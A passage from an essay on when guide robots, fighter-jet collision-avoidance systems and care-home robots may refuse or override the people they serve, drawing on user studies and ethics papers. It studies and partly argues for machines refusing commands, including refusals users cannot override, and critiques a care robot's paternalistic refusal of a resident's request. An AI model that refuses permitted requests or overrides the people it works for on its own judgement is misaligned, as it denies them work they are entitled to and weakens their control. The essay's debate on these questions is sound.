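Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes is less serious. Milli and colleagues show that a robot acts the same way whatever error rate it assumes, if it looks for the preferences that best fit the person's orders. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection, so the simpler method may be safer in practice.

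They also suggest a way to detect features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one taken alone. A good model should nearly always be able to, so if the robot's model often fails, it is probably missing a feature and the robot should keep obeying. This would be a sensible way to learn which routes a handler prefers, but a dangerous way to learn about traffic. If 1 crossing in 200 had a hazard, a robot that obeyed "forward" at ten kerbs would have about a 5 per cent chance of leading its handler into one.

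Milli and colleagues conclude that for now, robots should "err on the side of obedience". They are considering disagreements about what the person wants, and in their simulations no single mistake is catastrophic, so their conclusion need not conflict with a refusal threshold of 0.1 per cent. A guide can lean towards obeying the handler about where she wants to go, and towards refusing when there may be a hazard she can't perceive.

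### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Some fighter aircraft have a system that overrides the pilot when a crash is imminent. Pilots can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground if they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too closely on a target. According to DefenceTalk, this happened to 34 of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters between 1992 and 2004 and killed 24 people. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, explain that most existing systems only warned the pilot, who still had to react. The automatic system, Auto GCAS, performs what would be called a brief takeover in a guide, flying the aircraft out of danger and then returning control to the pilot.

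Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If so, the software waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

The designers set a high threshold for refusal, even though a missed hazard can kill the pilot. According to the FAA VAIL Project, a US civil aviation project, avoiding the ground is the lowest of the system's three main priorities. If the system is not sure that the danger is real, or that acting would make things safer, it does nothing.

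One reason is that a needless pull-up does much more harm than a short wait at a kerb, because it can distract or disorient the pilot. Another is that a pilot who gets too many needless pull-ups may switch the system off. This is an extreme form of the handler's distrust in the earlier example.

Needless activations can be very common. One ground-collision system protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated situations. Researchers then applied it to more than 3,000 hours of recorded flights and found that it would have intervened needlessly on over 30 per cent of them, with particular problems near airports.

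Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to pull the aircraft up because a computer reacts almost instantly. A pilot who still has time to pull up may be flying low on purpose, but one who has done nothing by the last moment is much more likely to be unable to act. A guide at a kerb has to act earlier, because the last safe moment comes before the first step into the road. In both cases, the cautious choice is the one that can still be changed a moment later, which is to stand still at the kerb and to let the pilot keep flying in the air.

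The pilot's override raises the same problem as a repeated "forward". NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that pilots insisted on having the final say, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. Extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots "changed that attitude". Lockheed Martin's description still includes an override, which helps a pilot who can see the ground and is deliberately flying low. An unconscious pilot can't use it, and a disoriented one might use it when he shouldn't, because he may feel certain that he is climbing when he isn't.

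In one recorded case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system started to roll the aircraft level and pull it up. The pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, seems to describe the same incident and reports it as the system's fourth confirmed save.

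Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots between late 2014, when it entered service, and around 2019. That is between two and three aircraft a year. The Air Force lost F-16s to ground collisions at a similar rate between 1992 and 2004, which makes the number of saves plausible, although not every F-16 had the system yet. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Both figures come from organisations that developed the system, and neither includes the number of needless pull-ups, so they don't show how many false alarms pilots put up with for each aircraft saved.

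## What handlers accept, and people who already know the risk

The pilots who tested Auto GCAS wanted the final say over a system that could take the controls from them. Blind people tend to want the final say over guide robots too, although many are content to let a robot lead while things go well. It is less clear how they would react to a robot that refused a "forward" command because of a car, since researchers have rarely tested this.

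### Who should be in charge

Hwang, Jung and colleagues interviewed 23 guide dog handlers and five trainers for *Towards Robotic Companions* (2024), asking about working with a dog and what they would want from a robot. The handlers had a median of 21 years' experience with guide dogs. The researchers also watched seven of the handlers walk familiar routes. None of the interviewees had used a guide dog robot, and they answered assuming that it would guide as well as a dog. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what handlers want from a competent guide than of what they would tolerate from a robot that makes mistakes.

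Several handlers wanted to keep authority over the robot. One said it might be less useful than a dog if she couldn't change its programme on the spot. Another could imagine typing in a destination and going straight there, but pointed out that "things happen" on the way.

Handlers are willing to let a guide choose much of the route, though, if they can overrule it with a word. As dogs learn regular routes, their handlers gradually stop giving directions. One woman said her dog takes her to her brother's back door, about four miles away, and that she hardly needs to speak after the first street crossing. Two others were going somewhere else when their dogs led them to a familiar grocery shop, and they had to tell the dogs "No". Handlers often leave this habit uncorrected, because on other days they do want to go to the shop.

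People may also want more control in real surroundings than in a laboratory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *I am the follower, also the boss*, gave blind and low-vision people a robotic cane and a robotic car that could guide them with full or partial autonomy. In a controlled study, the 12 participants walked better with full autonomy and rated it higher. In a field study, the nine participants made more use of partial autonomy because they wanted more control. A laboratory course gives people few reasons to disagree with a robot, so designers who test only there could overestimate how much control users will give up.

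Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Omakase*, studied what people do when a robot gets stuck. "Omakase" is Japanese for leaving the decision to someone else. Thirteen blind or low-vision people, two of whom used guide dogs, walked four routes through a busy museum in Japan with a suitcase-shaped robot. At one point on each route, two actors completely blocked the robot's path. Participants could follow passively, ask what was happening, or take charge by giving the robot commands or asking people to move. An experimenter walked behind the robot and answered questions for it, using only what it could detect.

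Nine of the 13 were willing to follow the robot passively, but all of them wanted to be able to question it and intervene. One participant said, "As long as we understand the situation, humans should make the decisions." But some participants didn't understand the situation, and told the people in front of them to move aside without realising they had joined a queue. In a museum this is only embarrassing, but a handler who misunderstands why her guide has stopped at a kerb could walk into traffic.

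None of these studies seems to have tested a refusal like a guide dog's. The museum robot stopped because it could not get past people, whatever its user had asked for. In *Exploring Levels of Control for a Navigation Assistant for Blind Travelers*, Ranganeni, Sinclair and colleagues (2023) gave nine people Glide, a device that steers and can apply its own brakes, so it could refuse. But they compared a mode in which the device directs the user with one in which the user directs the device. In *GuideNav* (2025), three handlers successfully followed a robot along routes they knew, including one of more than two kilometres there and back. This tested whether the robot could repeat a route, so even a handler who was happy with it had not yet had to accept a refusal she disagreed with.

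A proper test would need a robot that refuses the command "forward" sometimes because of a staged hazard and sometimes needlessly. Researchers could then record whether people wait, ask or insist, and whether hearing a reason changes what they do.

### What a spoken reason adds

A guide dog can stop, but it cannot tell its handler why. One handler interviewed by Hwang and colleagues said that dogs "make you figure it out". Handlers who can't find the reason by touch may decide to go on, and interviewees described people tripping off a kerb and falling into a pool as a result. A trainer recalled a former client who died on a subway platform after she heard a train, was sure it was hers, and told her dog to board when no train was there.

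The trainer's account doesn't make clear whether the dog refused. But it shows how words could help, because "there is no train at this platform" would have directly contradicted her mistaken belief.

In the museum, participants usually wanted information before they took control. When people standing still blocked the way, participants who stopped passively following the robot switched to asking questions 89 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave commands or spoke to bystanders. After getting information, participants took charge 89 per cent of the time if the people in the way were standing still, and went back to following the robot 79 per cent of the time if the people were walking past. They took charge so often in the first case partly because the actors would not move until someone asked them. Even so, the same stop called for different responses, and participants could choose between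 them once they knew the cause.

When a robot refuses to cross at a kerb, it should give a short reason. One handler told Hwang and colleagues that an electronic travel aid had distracted him with too much information in the city. "Car turning left" is enough information and takes about a second to say. The robot should stop before it speaks, because the handler may already be shifting her weight to step off.

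The reason a robot gives for stopping must also be the real one. Kamikubo and colleagues write that existing announcements such as "There is a person ahead" are too simple for many stops. They suggest giving the robot's planned speed, map of nearby obstacles and camera images to a model that handles images and language, and having it compose an explanation. The model could produce a plausible but wrong explanation. If the robot has stopped for a van but mentions a pedestrian, the handler may hear the pedestrian walk away and insist on crossing. A fixed phrase linked directly to the trigger for the stop would be less informative but safer.

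Robots may also lack some of the unspoken signals that dogs give. A guide dog trainer who walked blindfolded with the GuideNav robot said she could feel through the harness when a dog slowed as it approached a curve, but the robot gave fewer such cues. In *Robot-Assisted Group Tours for Blind People* (2026), participants who had experienced sudden movements wanted the robot to indicate what it was about to do. A robot that slowed smoothly and then gave its reason would combine the advantages of both kinds of guide.

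### Grounds for refusing, and how to word them

Under Briggs and Scheutz's five tests for accepting a command, a robot can refuse for reasons of knowledge, physical capacity, timing, role or permissibility. A person can respond differently to each. She can teach a robot that doesn't know how to do something, wait for one that is busy, or take the request elsewhere if the job belongs to another robot. If the robot has refused because the action is unsafe, she needs to know what the danger is before she can respond sensibly.

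In a 2015 demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a person told a small humanoid robot on a table to walk forward. It refused because there was no support ahead, and it set off only after the person promised to catch it. The promise worked because it addressed the robot's reason for refusing. By the same standard, a handler can properly answer a guide that has stopped for a step with "I know about the step", but not one that has stopped for a car with "I'm in a hurry". The demonstration showed that the method could work in a simple case, but it did not test how people react to refusals. The robot was also protecting itself, from a drop that the person could see.

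In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), including Briggs, Mirsky and Stone, consider how a care-home robot should word a refusal. The robot has to refuse to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes, and a blunt refusal could embarrass or upset the person who asked. The robot would tell a visitor that smoking is not allowed. It would apologize to Mohammed, a resident with depression, and offer to help him relax in another way, such as meditating, chewing gum or talking to a nurse.

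Paster and colleagues say the reply to Mohammed gives a reason, but their wording contains none. The visitor is told about the rule, while Mohammed learns only that the robot "cannot" fetch his bag. He may need the gentler tone, but without the reason he can't correct the robot if it has misunderstood him. They propose testing such replies in a simulation, a video game and an improvised scene with actors, but report no results.

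A robot can also explain a refusal without speaking. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) describes a handheld robot that helps a person arrange red and black tiles in a pattern. The user carries it between the tile stacks and the board and chooses the order of the work, while the robot places each tile precisely and tracks which tiles are still needed. When the user tries to pick up a black tile after all the black ones are in place, the robot refuses and points to the red stack. The gesture corrects the mistake and shows the next step, but a blind user would need the same information by touch or speech.

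In another experiment, the robot disobeyed people who had made no mistake. It used their gaze to predict where they wanted to put a block, then deliberately put it in a different, equally correct place. Users reported significantly more frustration than when the robot helped with their choice. The researchers wanted this reaction because it suggested that the robot had predicted users' intentions correctly. It also suggests that people mind a machine overriding their preferences even when the result is just as good. People probably resent justified refusals less, but the paper cannot show this because it gives no comparable frustration score for the refused tile.

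### Force

A guide dog uses little force when it refuses a command at the kerb. It stands still, and its handler can walk round it or let go of the harness. Mirsky and Stone would let a robot go further and use reasonable force to keep its handler out of danger.

Handlers seem to like a physically firm guide. Hwang and colleagues recommend making a robot light enough to carry but heavy enough to stop its handler when necessary. Kim and colleagues had 18 participants walk with a 25 kg four-legged robot that used two gaits, one of which made it yield more when pushed or pulled. Of the 12 who had a preference, nine wanted the robot to yield less. A guide dog user said the more yielding gait made him feel lost. But three participants liked being able to stop or redirect the robot, for example when a door was closing.

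These participants were judging how well they could follow an operator-controlled robot, so liking a firm handle doesn't mean they agreed to let a robot hold them back. It would help to separate the force a robot uses to keep itself still from the force it uses on the handler. If a robot plants its feet at the kerb, it stops leading her into the road, but she can still let go and walk on. It restrains her if it grips her wrist or has a strap she can't undo.

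A sensible rule would be that the handler can always let go. The robot could still resist through the handle or, if she is in the middle of the road, briefly pull her back from a car, as a dog does. Hwang and colleagues put the force of ordinary guiding at about 40 newtons, which would probably not knock her over. Much stronger pulls could injure someone with poor balance, so they would make sense only if the alternative were worse.

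Letting go of the dog protects the handler's freedom better than her safety, because it leaves her at the edge of a road without a guide, perhaps facing the wrong way. A robot should therefore give her a better option than obeying it or letting go.

### Whether she can overrule the robot

The best argument for a user override is that robots make mistakes. Hwang and colleagues warn that a robot might detect an object that isn't there and stop in the middle of a street, where standing still could get its handler hit. A handler who can't overrule it has to leave it behind to get out of the street. She may also have information the robot lacks, such as that the barrier ahead is a gate that opens. Finally, she is an adult who has to live with the result, and several handlers in the interviews cared about having authority for its own sake.

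The best argument against an override is that a handler is most likely to use it when she has missed the danger. A handler who had noticed the car would not want to overrule the robot. The woman on the subway platform was certain about her train, so an override that worked whenever the handler was certain would have let her go ahead. If the override is easy to use, handlers could also get into the habit of using it after the robot has refused needlessly a few times.

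The robot's decision to go on should depend on whether the handler has understood and answered its reason for stopping. If it reports a step and she says she knows about it, it should go on. If it reports a car turning across her path, it should wait until the car has gone. This delays her by a few seconds, and hardly anyone who understood the warning would want to go on. If the robot is stuck in the middle of a road, she should be able to tell it to go on or turn back, and it should choose the safer way of moving if it can.

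The override should also require a different word from "forward". Otherwise, a handler who repeats the command because she thinks the robot misheard would cancel the warning by accident.

### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Mirsky and Stone hold a robot's designers accountable when it overrides its handler. If the handler cannot overrule it, the designers' accountability should include any harm the robot causes by wrongly refusing a command, such as by freezing in a road. Slavkovik and colleagues would let this responsibility pass to a user who overrules the machine and accepts liability.

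This transfer is fair only if the robot has told her what she is accepting. If it says "obstacle ahead" when it has detected a moving car, and she overrules it, she has accepted only the risk of a bruised shin, so the manufacturer should remain responsible for a collision with the car. To settle such a case, investigators would need a record of what the robot detected, what it told her and how she replied. Asking her to accept liability at a noisy kerb is also of little use if she has no time to think. It would be better to agree beforehand on the kinds of hazard for which she can overrule the robot.

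Handlers may be too ready to blame themselves. One handler interviewed was hit by a drunk driver while walking with her first dog, and said it was partly her fault. Hwang and colleagues say handlers feel responsible because they have clear expectations of what their dogs can do, and doubt that people would understand a robot's abilities as clearly. A manufacturer should not be able to rely on a user's guilt to avoid responsibility for a fault she could not have known about.

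### When the handler already knows

One handler in the interviews regularly urges her dog past something it treats as unsafe. On some New York subway platforms, the stairs are so close to the track that she has to go round posts and other people. Her school taught her never to insist in this situation, but she grew up using the subway and knows there is sometimes no other way through.

The dog and its handler both know about the platform edge, so the dog has no extra information that would justify a refusal. Even if the dog could describe the platform, the handler would still want to go on. She is probably safer walking along the platform with the dog than without it, so a refusal could increase her risk. A robot in the same position should tell her anything she may have missed, such as a person standing in the narrowest part, and then help her past if she still wants to go.

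The school's rule still makes sense for dogs. A dog can't find out whether its handler knows about the edge or has mistaken it for something else, and if it learns to give in to its handler on one platform, it may do so on another. Such a strict rule is less necessary for a robot that can ask.

### Mohammed's cigarettes

Paster and colleagues describe a case further from the guide dog's. Mohammed has respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, and lives in a care home that forbids it. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum that is nearby. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette and refuses, because smoking conflicts with its standing aim of protecting his health.

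The conclusion may be wrong. Mohammed's insistence shows that he would rather have the bag than the gum, but he would insist just as much if he wanted his phone. Paster and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The robot could ask him what he wants from the bag and, if he wants the phone, bring it without the cigarettes.

Even if the robot is right about the cigarettes, Mohammed presumably knows that they are bad for his lungs. Paster and colleagues admit that their approach assumes he shares the robot's aim of keeping him healthy, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. This is a question of paternalism, or interfering with someone's choice for his own good.

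There is a case for letting the robot refuse Mohammed as a guide dog may refuse its handler. A handler wants her dog to protect her from a choice she would regret, and someone who is addicted or depressed may also make choices he would regret. A person can know a fact without being able to act on it. Mayol-Cuevas makes a similar point about a power drill that could stop before its user drills through a pipe, even when the user knows about the pipe but a mental block keeps him from stopping. The handler also agreed to be refused when she applied for a dog trained to do so. Mohammed could do the same by telling the staff, on a good day, that he wants to give up smoking and that the robot should not bring him cigarettes.

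The case against disobedience is stronger when Mohammed has made no such agreement. Unlike the handler at the kerb, he knows everything relevant and still asks for a cigarette, so a robot that refuses is replacing his judgement of what matters with its designers'. His depression does not show that he is unable to decide, and a robot that has guessed wrongly about a bag is poorly equipped to assess his mental capacity.

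The refusals also differ in how long they last and how easily the person can escape them. The dog obeys once the car has passed, a few seconds later, while a robot that refuses to help with cigarettes would still refuse next year. A handler can also let go of the harness, but a resident who can't walk to the next room has no similar option, so a robot that declines to help him may in practice be deciding whether he smokes.

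The robot therefore does not have a guide dog's permission to disobey Mohammed simply because smoking is bad for him. It could refuse because he had asked it to, or because the home bans smoking. If the ban is the reason, the robot should tell him so, as it would tell a visitor, and leave him to take up the rule with the staff. The ban may itself be paternalistic, but the staff have the power to change it.

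Blind people have particular reason to care when a guide refuses a command. One participant in the museum study worried that people who saw a robot doing everything would conclude that blind people can't do anything for themselves. A guide that refused whenever its designers disapproved of a risk would encourage that belief and keep blind people from taking risks that sighted people take every day.

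### Sorting refusals by reason

Slavkovik and colleagues do not require a perceptual gap. They sort refusals by the machine's reason and then decide whether the user may overrule it. The examples in this table come from their paper:

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food for the sandwich the user wants | No |
| Danger to the user | A surgeon wants to take an approach that a medical robot considers too risky | Yes |
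| Danger to the surroundings | An industrial robot could injure nearby workers | No |
| Danger to the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A user asks for phishing emails, or a passenger for an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | A user asks for a clean floor that another robot is due to clean | In an emergency |

The table supports giving Mohammed his cigarettes if the only objection is his own health. It would also let an alcoholic overrule a robot that refused to bring him a beer, another of the paper's examples. The same principle works badly when the danger is a silent car, because the handler may overrule the robot without understanding the danger. Slavkovik and colleagues' general demand for reasons partly addresses this. The table would be clearer with a separate row for dangers the user cannot perceive,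 allowing her to override the robot only after she has shown that she understands the danger.

### Danger to other people

The ordinary duty not to help one person endanger another gives a robot a separate reason to refuse, which doesn't depend on what its user knows. A guide dog's training gives it no concept of this duty. If a handler knowingly stepped in front of a car, the driver might swerve into a cyclist. She can accept a risk for herself but not for the cyclist. Likewise, Mohammed's right to damage his own lungs doesn't entitle him to fill a shared room with smoke or start a fire.

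Slavkovik and colleagues rule out overrides here because the people nearby cannot consent to the danger as the user can. That is usually true in traffic but less so in a crowd. In the museum, participants often said "excuse me", and the people in the way could step aside. Ten of the 13 participants preferred to take the lead in speaking to bystanders. A guide robot that stops to avoid bumping into someone should therefore tell its handler who is in the way, so that the handler can ask to pass and the bystander can agree.

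The rule should also apply only above a minimum level of risk. Every walk along a busy pavement carries some chance of knocking into someone, so a robot that had to stop for any such chance, however small, could never walk there.

A bigger problem with the table is that it lets users overrule the robot's ethical objections if they accept liability, even when other people would be harmed. A user could overrule its refusal to send phishing emails, for example, although the victims, like the workers beside the industrial robot, have not agreed to anything. An illegal U-turn can endanger other drivers too, although a passenger on the way to hospital may have a good reason to ask for one. It would be more consistent to ask who would be harmed before asking what kind of rule the command breaks. The user could then overrule a refusal that protects only herself, once she understands the danger, but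 not one that protects other people.
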